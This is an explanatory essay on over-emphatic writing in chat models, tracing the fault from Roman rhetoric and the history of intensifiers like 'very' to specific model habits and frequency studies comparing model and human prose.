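# Over-emphatic writing in chat models: superlatives, exaggeration and the loss of contrast

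## How emphasis works, and what over-intensity means

Over-intensity is a fault of style in which the wording of a text is more forceful than its content warrants, and stays so forceful throughout that the important points no longer stand out. Readers often complain of it in chat models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models may describe a routine matter with superlatives, dramatic contrasts and striking images. Roman teachers of rhetoric warned against the same fault, and linguists have since worked out how emphatic words lose their strength.

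Emphasis and content can vary separately, as an invented notice about a town library illustrates. A plain version might run:

> The town library reopened on Monday after eight months of repairs. Builders replaced the roof and added twelve desks upstairs. The lift is still out of order, so visitors who cannot climb the stairs should ask at the front counter.

With as much emphasis as the sentences will hold, it becomes:

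> After eight truly gruelling months of repairs, the town library made its triumphant return on Monday. Builders did not just replace the roof; they gave the whole building a breathtaking new crown, and upstairs they added an incredible twelve desks. Crucially, the lift is still completely out of order, so visitors who cannot climb the stairs should absolutely ask at the front counter, the beating heart of the library.

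Both notices give the same facts: the day, the length of the repairs, the roof, the desks, the broken lift and where to get help. For a visitor in a wheelchair, only the lift matters. A single "please note" would make it stand out in the plain notice, but in the emphatic one "crucially" is easy to miss among "triumphant", "breathtaking" and "incredible".

### The terms

An intensifier is a word that strengthens another, like "truly" in "truly gruelling". In *Very jolly and really wild*, a study of Canadian speech, Merx (2018) gives "very famous" as an example of an intensifier moving a quality up a scale and "completely restored" as an example of one marking the top. Grammarians call words like "very" boosters and words like "completely" maximizers. "Booster" can also mean a word that signals the writer's conviction ("the repairs clearly took too long"), as opposed to a hedge, which signals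 reserve ("the repairs perhaps took too long").

A superlative puts something at the top of a comparison. The comparison can be a measured one, as in "Everest is the highest mountain above sea level". In "we had the most wonderful evening", the superlative makes no particular comparison and works as an intensifier. Hyperbole is a statement that the writer makes stronger than the facts and expects the reader to discount. *MOVER* (Zhang and Wan, 2021), a paper on generating hyperbole by computer, gives the example "it took you centuries to get dressed". No list of words will reliably detect hyperbole. For *HypoGen*, Tian, Sridhar and Peng (2021) collected Reddit sentences containing "literally" and found both literal and exaggerated ones, including a definition of "postgraduate" and a description of a boyfriend so hungry that he "literally swallowed his plate".

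Register is the way of writing that people expect in a given situation. "The patient died at 4.10" suits a hospital record but not the opening of a eulogy. Intensifiers are more typical of spoken and personally involved language, according to the *Introduction* to a Cambridge book on intensifiers in trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. In its first examples, from a trial in 1781, each lawyer chose a strength of wording to suit the case. The defence called a letter "of very little importance", while the prosecution called the intelligence at issue "extremely important" to the enemy and "infinitely detrimental" to the country.

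Such choices work because emphasis is relative. Readers judge a word like "crucial" against the writer's ordinary level, so a strong word marks a point only where weaker words surround it. Ordinary speech usually provides that contrast. The same *Introduction* quotes the linguist Sali Tagliamonte's observation that most of the time people use no intensifier, even where they could. Merx's figures come from casual interviews with 18 residents of Victoria. Of 510 adjectives that could have taken an intensifier, 44.3 per cent had one, which is more than Tagliamonte's remark might suggest but still less than half.

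### Cicero and Quintilian

Cicero's *Orator*, a treatise of 46 BC, gives the public speaker three tasks, each with its own style. The plain style, for proving a case, stays close to conversation and uses little ornament. The middle style, for pleasing the audience, is smoother and richer in metaphor. The grand style, which Cicero admires most, is for stirring the audience's passions. A good speaker chooses among them by subject, treating small matters simply, middling ones with moderation and great ones with force. Cicero gives examples from his own career. A dispute over the wording of a legal order called for definitions and explanation, praise of the general Pompey called for the middle style, and a case in which he saw the honour of the republic at stake called for the full force of the grand style.

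Cicero considers the grand style the riskiest of the three for a speaker to rely on alone. A speaker who commands only the plain style may still be great, and one who commands only the middle style risks only a minor failure. But a speaker who commands only the grand style "will scarcely appear to be in his senses". Cicero compares someone who can say nothing calmly, and who starts to exaggerate before the audience is ready, to a drunk among sober people. He thinks that excess generally offends more than deficiency.

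Cicero also describes a painting of the sacrifice of Iphigenia. The priest Calchas looks troubled, Ulysses looks more so, and Menelaus weeps. Agamemnon, the girl's father, has his head covered, because no brush could render his grief. Cicero is discussing propriety, but the painting also shows degrees of emphasis, with the strongest left unpainted.

Cicero's earlier dialogue, *De Oratore Book 3*, explains more directly why a speaker should hold something back. He wants some shade in a speech so that the lit part seems to stand out, and ornaments placed at intervals rather than spread evenly. He reports that the actor Roscius subdued one line so that he could put his whole strength into the next.

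Over a century later the Roman teacher Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), applied the same reasoning to the polished one-line reflections then in fashion. He argues that crowded reflections get in each other's way, just as figures in a painting need space between them so that one does not cast its shadow on another. Ornaments, he writes, are "invisible when the language is of uniform splendour", like stars in daylight. He complains of speakers who deliver every sentence as an epigram, and is equally critical of those who avoid all ornament for fear of falling and achieve only "a perpetual flatness".

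Elsewhere in the same book Quintilian sets limits to hyperbole, which he defines as "an elegant straining of the truth". Hyperbole can also make things smaller, as in a joke he quotes from Cicero about a farm so small that its owner could hurl it from a sling, if it did not first drop through the hole. He says every hyperbole goes beyond what is believable, but it must keep some proportion because it easily becomes affectation. A speaker who raises a laugh without meaning to looks foolish. Hyperbole becomes a virtue when the subject itself is abnormal, because when the facts are too large for words, it is better to overstate them than to understate them.

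A reopened library does not meet that condition. Quintilian also writes that hyperbole "lies, though without any intention to deceive". He does not add that this innocence depends on an audience that knows which statements to discount. If a writer inflates every sentence, the audience has to discount all of them, including those the writer meant exactly.

### How intensifiers wear out

Cicero and Quintilian were concerned with single speeches, but linguists have found a similar loss of contrast in whole vocabularies over centuries. In the account Merx summarises, an intensifier spreads because it is forceful. As more people use it for longer, it becomes familiar and feels weaker, and speakers turn to a fresher word. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, offer a reason why familiarity should matter. In two studies, they found that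 people interpret longer and rarer intensifiers as stronger. Their explanation is that these words take more effort to produce, and listeners infer that the effort had a purpose. The experiments compared different words rather than following one word through time, so they are only indirect evidence that intensifiers weaken with use.

"Very" is the best-documented case. Breban and Davidse (2016), in *The history of very*, traced it from the thirteenth century, when English borrowed it from Old French in religious phrases such as "warrai man and godd warrai", meaning "true man and true god". It goes back to the Latin *verus*, "true". They then sorted samples of its uses by period:

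| Period | "Very" describing a noun ("true", "genuine", "loyal") | "Very" strengthening an adjective or adverb |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1500 | 54.5% | 6.5% |
| 1500–1710 | 1.65% | 79.15% |
| 1710–1920 | 0% | 66% |
| since 1995 | 0% | 86.5% |

"Very" shifted from meaning "true" to meaning "to a high degree" through phrases that could be read either way. "Very wise men" could mean men who were truthful and wise, or men who were wise to a high degree. In "a very true copy" the two adjectives meant nearly the same, so a reader could take the first as merely reinforcing the second. Once that reading was established, "very" could strengthen words unrelated to truth, and it gradually lost its old meaning. Breban and Davidse also describe how speakers add a second emphatic word when the first weakens, as in "the very same", where "same" already conveyed the meaning.

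"Really" also began as a claim about truth, and is now following "very". In Merx's interviews, the oldest speakers favoured "very", while the middle-aged and youngest increasingly used "really", though a pilot study with six people in each age group can only suggest a trend. Words for fear have become intensifiers too. *From Insanely Jealous to Insanely Delicious*, by Luo, Jurafsky and Levin, models computationally how "awfully" moved from "awfully behaved", where it still describes bad conduct, to "awfully nice", and measures how such words drift from the meaning of their source. The same cycle occurs in Danish, where Jensen's *Fornyelse og genanvendelse af forstærkere i dansk* (2025) describes speakers adopting new intensifiers and reviving old ones.

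These changes took generations. We can infer from them that a word can also lose force within a single document, after a reader has met it ten times in two pages, but the history of "very" does not prove it. The inference agrees with what Cicero and Quintilian observed of speeches.

### Two conditions for over-intensity

The Roman advice and the history of intensifiers point to two separate properties of a text, its average level of emphasis and its range of emphasis. The range, or rhetorical dynamics, is how much more emphatic the strongest sentences are than the ordinary ones. A text is over-intense when its average is high for its subject and register and its range is narrow.

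Suppose readers scored each sentence for forcefulness from 0 to 10 and gave those in the emphatic library notice 8, 9 and 8. The average is above 8, and the strongest sentence is one point above the others. These scores are invented, and measuring the range of real texts takes more care, but they show why the definition needs both parts.

A text is over-intense only if its sentences have both a high average score and a narrow range of scores. A good funeral speech might score 6, 6, 10 and 6. Its average would be 7, but the third sentence would be four points above the others, so mourners would know which one mattered. A railway timetable or laboratory protocol might score 1, 1 and 2. With such a narrow range it may be dull, and may even bury a warning that deserved more force, but it overstates nothing. Its flatness is the perpetual kind Quintilian described, which needs a different remedy.

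What counts as "high" depends on the register, since enthusiasm that is normal in a wedding toast would be alarming in an accident report. In practice, an editor who tones down every sentence of the emphatic notice by the same amount lowers the average but leaves the range unchanged, so the lift is no easier to find. Leaving the other sentences plain and giving the lift a 7 would both lower the average and widen the range.

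### How developers make a chat model

A chat model acquires its style and abilities in several stages of training. In the first, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the same register. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

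A chat model writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay on one emphatic device in model prose, points out that the model cannot take back a token, whereas a human writer can delete an overblown phrase before anyone sees it. Models that reason at length before answering can draft in that reasoning, but they still produce the answer one token at a time.

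The second stage is instruction tuning. Developers continue the training on examples of requests paired with good answers, which teaches the model to respond to a request instead of merely continuing it. Preference training comes next. People, or other AI models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. A common method turns the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that a judge would prefer the first answer:

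P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival is thus predicted to win 73 per cent of the time. The chat model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Each answer typically gets a single score, which combines the judges' opinion of the content with their taste in wording.

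## The devices models use to sound emphatic

Almost all the devices that make chat-model prose emphatic are older than the models. Miessler (2026), in *AI Cliches Are Old Rhetoric on Autoplay*, searched a collection of AI-generated text for tells, meaning words or patterns much more common in model text than in comparable human text. Every tell Miessler flagged had a name in classical rhetoric. Human writers benefit from using these devices occasionally, but constant use causes problems. Most lists of tells come from irritated readers. They are good evidence that a device exists, but only counting can show how often models use it.

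### Superlatives and claims of significance

A superlative is useful when it ranks things. A reader who finds "the most important step is to switch off the power" in a manual knows what to do first. Changing this to "the single most important step" adds only emphasis, since only one step can be the most important. If a model uses that phrase for three different steps in one answer, at least two of the claims are false, and the reader still does not know where to begin.

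Models also pile up intensifiers and superlatives in descriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, shows its answers beside those of the older GPT-5.2 Instant. One prompt asked for the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season and why it mattered. GPT-5.2 Instant wrote of a "generational" player, a "historic" off-season, a "sustainable juggernaut" and two "hyper-aggressive, mega-spending" teams. Sports journalism tolerates a good deal of such language, but OpenAI points out that the model was describing a signing from the previous off-season.

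A claim of significance presents a fact as part of something larger. Historians often make such claims, and a historian who calls a treaty a turning point can be expected to explain what changed afterwards. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a field guide maintained by volunteer editors, gives examples from articles where the claim has little support. According to one, the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 marked "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". In another, the writer saw "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance" in the Spanish spelling of a Philippine town's name. In a draft about an early German aircraft engine, the writer admitted that the engine "saw only limited application" but still claimed a place for it in the broader history of aviation.

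The editors think that such claims often replace information. In their example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", a phrase that would fit many other people. The subject ends up "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated", so the wording can get stronger while the text contains less to justify it. The guide is about Wikipedia, where puffery is easy to spot because the register is neutral, and its editors warn that people write this way too.

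The wording of these claims changes over time. Most of the guide's examples date from 2024 and 2025. By October 2026, the editors were listing vague statements of connection and stock emphasis on a subject's media coverage among the most common signs in new AI-generated text. In conversation, the claim can be a short remark, such as "that's rare, and it matters", an example from codepoetics's essay *What does AI writing feel like?*

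### Corrective contrast

Corrective contrast denies one description and replaces it with a grander one. GPT-5.2 Instant closed its summary of the baseball deal with "It's not just a signing — it's a signal", then explained that the signal concerned the economics of the sport. Boggia's essay calls the device epanorthosis, a term from rhetoric, while Miessler calls it paradiastole.

Brutus's speech after the murder in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* shows what the device is for. He tells the crowd that he killed Caesar "not that I loved Caesar less, but that I loved Rome more". Some of his listeners suspect that he hated Caesar, so he has a reason to deny it. But nobody had suggested that the baseball signing was only a signing. The prompt was a question about the game's long-term outlook, which already assumes that the deal had wider effects.

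If nobody believes the description being denied, the first half of the sentence tells the reader nothing. The second half still sounds somewhat stronger by comparison, which may be why the pattern is tempting. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, calls it "a great writing technique, used in moderation". In Oremus's 2026 Atlantic article *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, Elyas Masrour, an engineer at the AI-detection company Pangram, says that all the major chatbots rely on it to varying degrees.

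A shorter, related device is the chain of denials, such as "no fluff, no filler, no jargon". The programmer Simon Willison was tired of articles full of such phrases, and in July 2026 he had a model build a tool that highlights such patterns (Willison 2026, *LLM cliché highlighter*). Denials can help when readers are likely to expect the thing denied, as with "no booking, no entrance fee" on a museum poster. In Willison's example, however, the claim to have left out fluff is itself unnecessary.

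Users have tried to forbid corrective contrast, with mixed results. Ace Linguist (2025) told ChatGPT to stop using it because everyone was making fun of it. ChatGPT's apology was also emphatic. It opened with a crying emoji and "Busted again", described the habit as "deep in my bones" and called it "algorithmically chef's kiss predictable".

### Announcements of candour

Some phrases prepare the reader for frankness. A surgeon who says "I have to be honest with you" before explaining that an operation may fail gives the patient a moment to get ready. The phrase works because the surgeon saves it for serious news. When a model writes "the brutally honest question" or "let's be real" before an ordinary remark, it prepares the reader for something serious that doesn't follow. If it does so in every answer, the reader may also start to doubt that sentences without such phrases are frank.

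Models keep using the same kind of emphatic phrase, even as their favourite wordings change. codepoetics lists "honest reads" among the visible habits of recent model prose. Willison's tool flags, among other patterns, "worth naming", as in "That loss is real and it's worth naming". Here the writer insists that a feeling is real and then adds that it is worth mentioning.

Models also use related phrases to signal that something important or surprising is coming. Fast Company Middle East reports that Willison's tool tracked about ten signs in July 2026 and that a later version tracks 38, including "Here's the twist", "The punchline is" and "Don't take my word for it". A storyteller can use "here's the twist" to build suspense before a real reversal, but an explanation of mortgage rates may have no reversal, and then the phrase only delays the next fact.

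### Threes, one-liners and closing lines

Miessler calls three matching adjectives in a row a tricolon, the classical term for a series of three parallel parts. A reader notices the pattern at the second item and can feel it finish at the third. In Julius Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", the first two verbs convey little information and the third reports the victory. An article from the University of Calgary (2025) describes the rule of three as a staple of marketing and other industries, and notes that people who have never used a chatbot also write this way.

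A writer who groups facts in threes by default has to find a third when there are only two and drop one when there are four. For example, "No fluff, no filler, no jargon" contains only two ideas, since fluff and filler are the same thing.

A one-line paragraph gets its emphasis from the white space around it. A single sentence set alone after a long paragraph makes the reader pause, but this effect is lost when most paragraphs are one line long.

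The isolated line is often also an aphorism, a short general statement that sounds quotable. In *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, Goedecke analysed a Reddit comment that scolded someone for quarrelling over a debt. He was sure, from its style alone, that ChatGPT had written it. He found that the comment repeatedly used a short punchy sentence, then a contrast, then a closing one-liner. It ended by accusing the person of making a "family warzone" out of a trivial debt, and then of having lit the match. Goedecke's plain version was that the person was at fault "for causing so much drama about the money". He did not want to eliminate these devices, because prose without short sentences or contrasts can be very dry.

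Goedecke was writing in the period of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that most users have since stopped using, and he thought that Anthropic's Claude was free of the style. *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, August 2026) makes nearly the opposite comparison. It describes Claude as writing in "short punchy sentences" and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 as more normal. Each post relies on one reader's impressions, but together they suggest that the style does not belong to any one company. One of cmart's examples comes from a guide to changing web browsers, which cmart attributes to Claude because of its voice. The example begins "Menu layout? Nearly the same", then uses a corrective contrast to assure readers that they are not relearning a browser. cmart thought that Claude Opus 5 still had the style and that Fable, another Claude model, might have a little less of it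 than earlier models.

A short sentence is over-emphatic only if it sounds more significant than its content is, so readers looking for one-liners can also flag plain statements by mistake. *All Tropes*, from tropes.fyi, a website that collects model habits, defines the "quotable one-liner" as a line that sounds wise but contains no information. One of its examples is "Story points are a planning tool with no fixed unit." That sentence does inform anyone who thought a story point, a measure software teams use to estimate work, was a fixed number of hours.

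### Bold type, dashes and emoji

Emphasis can also be visual. Bold type helps a reader who is scanning for one thing, such as a dose or a deadline. When every item in a list begins with a bold phrase, the bold shows where items start but no longer shows which ones matter. Italics show which word to stress. Alexander quotes a complaint that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, tended to italicise the last word of a sentence, which English readers tend to stress anyway.

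Dashes can also emphasize a clause by setting it apart more strongly than a comma would. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes Wikipedia editors who say that models use dashes to imitate "punched up" sales writing, and put them where people would more often use commas, colons or brackets.

Emoji can add a tone that plain text lacks, which is useful in a short message between friends. GPT-5.2 Instant's baseball answer used them to decorate a list of economic trends: a bag of money for payrolls, a star for young players, a rising chart for team values and scales for labour relations. GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, put a mailbox emoji at the end of a poem about a postman's last day. The poem ends with a door "finally, quietly / shut", and the emoji comes just after the silence that the line break was meant to create.

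### Images that join the abstract to the concrete

In fiction and poetry, models rely heavily on images. The best-known account is *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a 2025 Tumblr essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It compares stories by DeepSeek-R1 with a metafictional story about AI and grief by an unreleased OpenAI model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published that story to show that the model was good at creative writing. In both companies' models, nostalgebraist found a constant supply of striking phrases, which he called "eyeball kicks".

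The term comes from the poet Allen Ginsberg, who used it for the jolt of putting two unlike things side by side. His standard example is the "hydrogen jukebox" in *Howl*, the 1950s poem that gave the essay its title. "Hydrogen" recalls the hydrogen bomb and "jukebox" recalls a bar, so the words clash, but both fit Ginsberg's line, in which people sit in a bar listening for the end of the world.

Models' metaphors typically attach something abstract to something that can be seen, touched or tasted. Alexander reprints several examples. In the OpenAI story, emotions are "dyed and draped over sentences", and absence and latency are "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". In one of R1's stories, a jar of a man's laughter breaks and "the sound pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". By the end of the next sentence, R1 has also described the laughter as ripe and beginning to ferment.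 A human writer might have chosen one of these images and worked out its consequences, but R1 moves on to the next before the reader can think about the first.

One complaint about R1 that Alexander reprints in Astral Codex Ten is that reprompting it after a story you dislike is "almost pointless", because the next story has the same features in a different arrangement.

Readers disagree about how empty the phrases are. The critic known as Coagulopath argued, in a comment on Mills's newsletter, that R1's line about trying to "carve God from the wood of your own hunger" seems profound for a moment but contains no thoughts. Alexander thinks the OpenAI model's line about emotions draped over sentences more or less makes sense, and becomes grating only when something similar turns up every three sentences. On that view, the individual image is acceptable, but no sentence around it is plain enough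 to contrast with it.

In *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (New York Times Magazine, December 2025), the journalist Sam Kriss complains that later models keep telling the reader that things are quiet, ghostly or faint, in prose that is none of these. Read's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* reproduces much of Kriss's evidence. When Kriss asked an OpenAI model for a story about a party, the story included a "quiet gap within the noise". In a 759-word essay about pebbles, the word "quiet" appeared ten times, and the pebbles "carry the ghosts of the boulders they were".

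A single use of "quiet" can calm a scene. Ten uses have the effect of a superlative, because the writer is asserting a quality that the scene should convey. *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025) gives an older example of the same confusion. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch, Kriss asked it for an extremely funny episode of *The Simpsons*, and it wrote a script in which the family members tickle one another and laugh. Kriss says that models no longer make that particular mistake, but he thinks they still substitute the signs of an effect for the effect itself.

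Kriss suggests that models write such images because they have never experienced the world. He contrasts them with Virginia Woolf's "great plateful of blue water", which joins two things a person might have seen, a bay and a full plate. Read doubts this explanation and suspects that training rewards an easy effect. Kriss's findings also may not generalize, since they come from a handful of his own prompts. Indisputably's *What the New York Times Gets Right (and Wrong) About AI Writing*, a reply to his essay, objects that AI writing varies widely and that instructions can steer it towards a particular tone or genre with surprising accuracy.

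Similar images were still common after Kriss wrote. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement includes a GPT-5.2 Instant poem about the same retiring postman. In the poem, old stoops remember his footsteps, he feels "the weight of every morning", and his hands tremble "not from age, but from the tenderness of leaving". The last phrase is a corrective contrast, and it also explains the feeling that the reader was supposed to infer. In non-fiction, the images are more often mechanical or architectural. codepoetics mocks "load-bearing insights" and "quiet devastations", which both join an idea to something physical or audible, and cmart finds eyeball kicks in Claude's technical prose.

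Readers have also suspected prize-winning fiction of being machine-written. The American research institute Ai2 (2026) describes how they flagged a story that had won a Commonwealth Foundation prize, an episode that became known as GrantaGate. Such suspicions do not prove who wrote a story, and people wrote overwrought metaphors long before language models existed.

### A worked example: dating in San Francisco

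Another prompt in OpenAI's announcement is "why can't i find love in san francisco". OpenAI chose GPT-5.2 Instant's answer as an example of a tone that could feel "cringe", so it may not be typical. The announcement prints the answer in full, so readers can see how the devices work together.

The answer opens with reassurance, gives six numbered reasons, poses a dramatic question and ends by asking the user for details. Some of its lines are easy to put more plainly:

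| GPT-5.2 Instant's wording | Device | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Denial of something the user had not said | (leave out) |
| "Dating in San Francisco is uniquely challenging." | Superlative | Many people find it hard to date in San Francisco. |
| "Here's what's really going on" | Announcement of candour | Some possible reasons: |
| "Ambition is magnetic — but it also delays emotional availability." | Aphorism, with an abstract quality made physical | People who work long hours may have little time for a relationship. |
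| "Choice overload kills momentum." | One-line paragraph | With so many profiles to look at, people may not follow up on a match. |
| "The Brutally Honest Question" | Announcement of candour, as a heading | Are you meeting people who want the same kind of relationship as you? |

OpenAI singled out the first of these lines as unnecessary and unhelpful. The user had asked about a city, but the model replied as if the user feared being defective. It later returned to that fear with "None of those mean you're unlovable", which raises a worse possibility than anything in the question.

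The layout adds to the emphasis. Each of the six numbered reasons ends with a one-sentence paragraph, so the pause that should mark a special point comes every time. One of these closing lines is "Even high-achieving, attractive, socially skilled people struggle here", which uses three adjectives in a row and also compliments the reader. In another, people "quietly raise the bar", where "quietly" seems to add nothing. The headings are emphatic too. In "The Gender Imbalance Is Real", the words "Is Real" stress a claim that nobody had disputed. "The Paradox of High Standards" is the heading for an unsurprising point, that people with high standards are slower to settle.

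The plain versions also make the content easier to judge. "Uniquely challenging" implies a comparison with every other city, but the model gives no figures for any of them. A user could check the statement that some age groups in San Francisco have more men than women. Most of the other reasons are reasonable guesses about ambitious people who move often, so "may" suits them better than "really".

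The reply signals three times that its main point has arrived, with "what's really going on", a heading that begins "But Here's the Important Part", and a question presented as brutally honest. The question is fairly gentle. Its two options are that the user can't find love or that the user is surrounded by people who "aren't wired for the kind of love you want", and the second puts the fault in everyone else.

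An editor who wanted to emphasise one thing could choose a suggestion from the sixth reason, where it is the third of four bullet points. The model mentions there that the user may be meeting people in the wrong places, and contrasts dating apps with spaces for shared interests. This is among the few parts of the answer that the user could act on that week. A plain version might read:

> Many people in San Francisco work long hours or expect to move away soon, which can make it harder to find a lasting relationship. If you mostly use dating apps, you could try a club or class where you would see the same people every week. Do you usually struggle to meet people, or do things end after a few dates?

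The rewrite has no intensifiers, and the advice is easy to find because the surrounding sentences are unemphatic. It keeps the closing request for details, the plainest and perhaps most useful part of the original. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer to the same prompt left out "you're not broken", but it still opened by reassuring the user that there is usually nothing wrong with people who struggle with dating there, and one of its headings was "Honest answer".

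## Emphatic wording in models and human writers, measured

Most researchers who compare emphasis in model and human writing count words and short phrases, which is quick to do across thousands of articles. Their results depend on which words they count and, even more, on which human texts they use for comparison. They have found that emphasis differs greatly between companies' models, and that models use some kinds of emphasis less than people do.

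### The rate ratio

To compare models fairly with human writers, researchers ask a model to write on the same topics. An article about volcanoes will probably contain "massive" more often than one about tax returns, whoever writes it. Researchers also divide the count of each word by the length of the texts, because longer texts have room for more occurrences. They usually report the result as occurrences per 1,000 words.

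Suppose the human articles on a set of topics come to 1,000,000 words and contain "highly" 200 times, a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 words. A model's articles on the same topics come to 800,000 words and contain "highly" 1,040 times, a rate of 1.3 per 1,000. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives:

1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5

This invented model uses "highly" 6.5 times as often as the human writers. A ratio of 1 would mean that both use the word equally often, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the model uses it less.

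A word can have a high ratio of model use to human use and still be rare in the model's writing. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human texts in the comparison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku used "robust" about 30 times as often. But the human texts contained "delve into" less than once per million tokens, and "robust" about 35 times. Multiplying these human rates by the ratios shows that Llama wrote "delve into" about once in 9,400 tokens, while Haiku wrote "robust" about once in 960, which is about ten times as often.

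A phrase that the human writers never used has no ratio, because the calculation would divide by zero. A ranking by ratio can therefore leave out some of a model's most distinctive phrases.

Word counts also don't distinguish between different uses of a word. "Highly" adds emphasis in "a highly exciting season", but in "highly pathogenic avian influenza" it is part of a technical term. These counts are best for comparing the average level of emphasis in large collections of text. They are little help in judging whether a particular text makes its main point stand out.

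### Graphite's comparison of nine models

The largest comparison is Graphite's *AI Tells* (Druck, September 2026), which covers 10,000 human articles and 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, describes Graphite as a digital marketing agency. Such agencies have a commercial interest in how AI writing compares with human writing, but anyone can download Graphite's articles and counts to check them.

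All nine models received the same prompt, which did not ask them to imitate people or avoid known habits, so the study measures how they write web articles by default. Graphite counted a word, phrase or pattern as a tell if a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers and its frequency passed a minimum threshold. It found nearly 13,000 tells across the models, but many are as neutral as "in addition", so the total does not measure emphasis.

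Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 favoured superlative phrases such as "single most". It also made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as the human writers.

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, used corrective phrases 12 times as often as the human writers. Some of these phrases are less dramatic than the corrective contrasts that readers complain about. Graphite's group includes "not just", which often introduces a grander description, but also "rather than", as in "use oil rather than butter". Astra also often used "need not" and "not necessarily", which limit a claim, so its high ratio may partly reflect cautious wording. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports early signs that models overuse corrective contrast in some genres and underuse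 it in others.

These preferences are fairly specific to each company. Graphite found that 65 per cent of tells occurred in only one company's models. An editor who learned to remove intensifiers from Gemini's drafts would need to look for different phrases in Astra's.

### Scores for mannered prose

Graphite also tried to measure something that no list of words can capture. Anthropic uses the term "mannered prose" for writing that puts metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 read the articles on 1,000 of the topics and score each one from 0 to 100 for this quality. Franzen gives the average scores for the human writers and three of the models:

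| Writer | Average score | Compared with human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 6.65 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.91 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.57 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.75 | 2.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored about 2.5 times as high as the human writers.

These ratios need more caution than ratios of word counts, because an article that scores 10 for mannered prose is not necessarily twice as mannered as one that scores 5. Claude Opus 5 averaged about ten points more than the human writers on a 100-point scale, which sounds like a smaller gap than "2.5 times". The scores are also one model's opinion of style, and another judge might disagree about which metaphors are helpful and which are flourishes. Claude Opus 5 does not seem to have favoured its own writing, since it gave its own articles the highest average for mannered prose in the table.

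Claude Opus 5.5 came out a few days after the September study. An October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that Opus 5.5's mannered-prose score was 37 per cent lower than Opus 5's. The score had risen by 19 per cent between Opus 4 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also used some of Opus 5's common emphatic phrases less often. For example, Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did.

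Other emphatic phrases remained common in Opus 5.5. It used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers, and "why … matters" 92 times as often. It used "is more than a …", followed by a sentence or clause beginning with "it", 98 times as often as they did. That pattern often leads to a grander description. Opus 5.5 differed from Astra in its superlatives, using "the most powerful" about 24 times as often. In all, Graphite counted 2,548 tells in Opus 5.5, 4 per cent fewer than in Opus 5.

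By some measures the newest models in the study were less emphatic than people. Astra used em dashes 88 per cent less often than the human writers. Opus 5.5 used 0.015 per 1,000 words, down from 2.92 for Opus 5, which was close to the human rate. Astra also used a group of well-known signs of AI writing, including "delve" and "landscape", 29 per cent less often than people. Franzen quotes Druck's guess that developers test for familiar habits and try to remove them. If they do, a drop in those habits is weak evidence that the rest of the prose has become plainer.

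Newer models are already available, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They may have different favourite phrases, but their companies' styles probably remain distinct. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a November study of authorship, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the work of the three biggest laboratories' models almost perfectly. They could have done so without using emphasis as a clue, so the result supports only the claim that the model families write differently.

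### Thirteen models and 24 features

Mahapatra's May 2026 study covers more models but contains less about emphasis. Each of 13 models wrote 1,000 answers to 15 essay questions, such as one on the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. Mahapatra counted 24 features in the answers and compared their rates with those in a sample of 100,000 documents from a collection used to train language models.

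Fewer than half of the features have much to do with emphasis. "Delve into" and "navigate" are recognisable habits, but they do not make a statement stronger. The features in this table do affect emphasis, or at least the confidence of a claim:

| Feature | Average rate in models (human rate = 1) | Effect on emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 169 | More |
| "Robust" | 6.8 | More |
| "Fundamentally" | 5.7 | More |
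| Hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" | 0.83 | Slightly more, because hedges are fewer |
| "Arguably" | 0.57 | More, because this hedge is rarer |
| Em dashes | 0.18 | Less |
| "Certainly" or "Absolutely" opening a sentence | 0 | Less |

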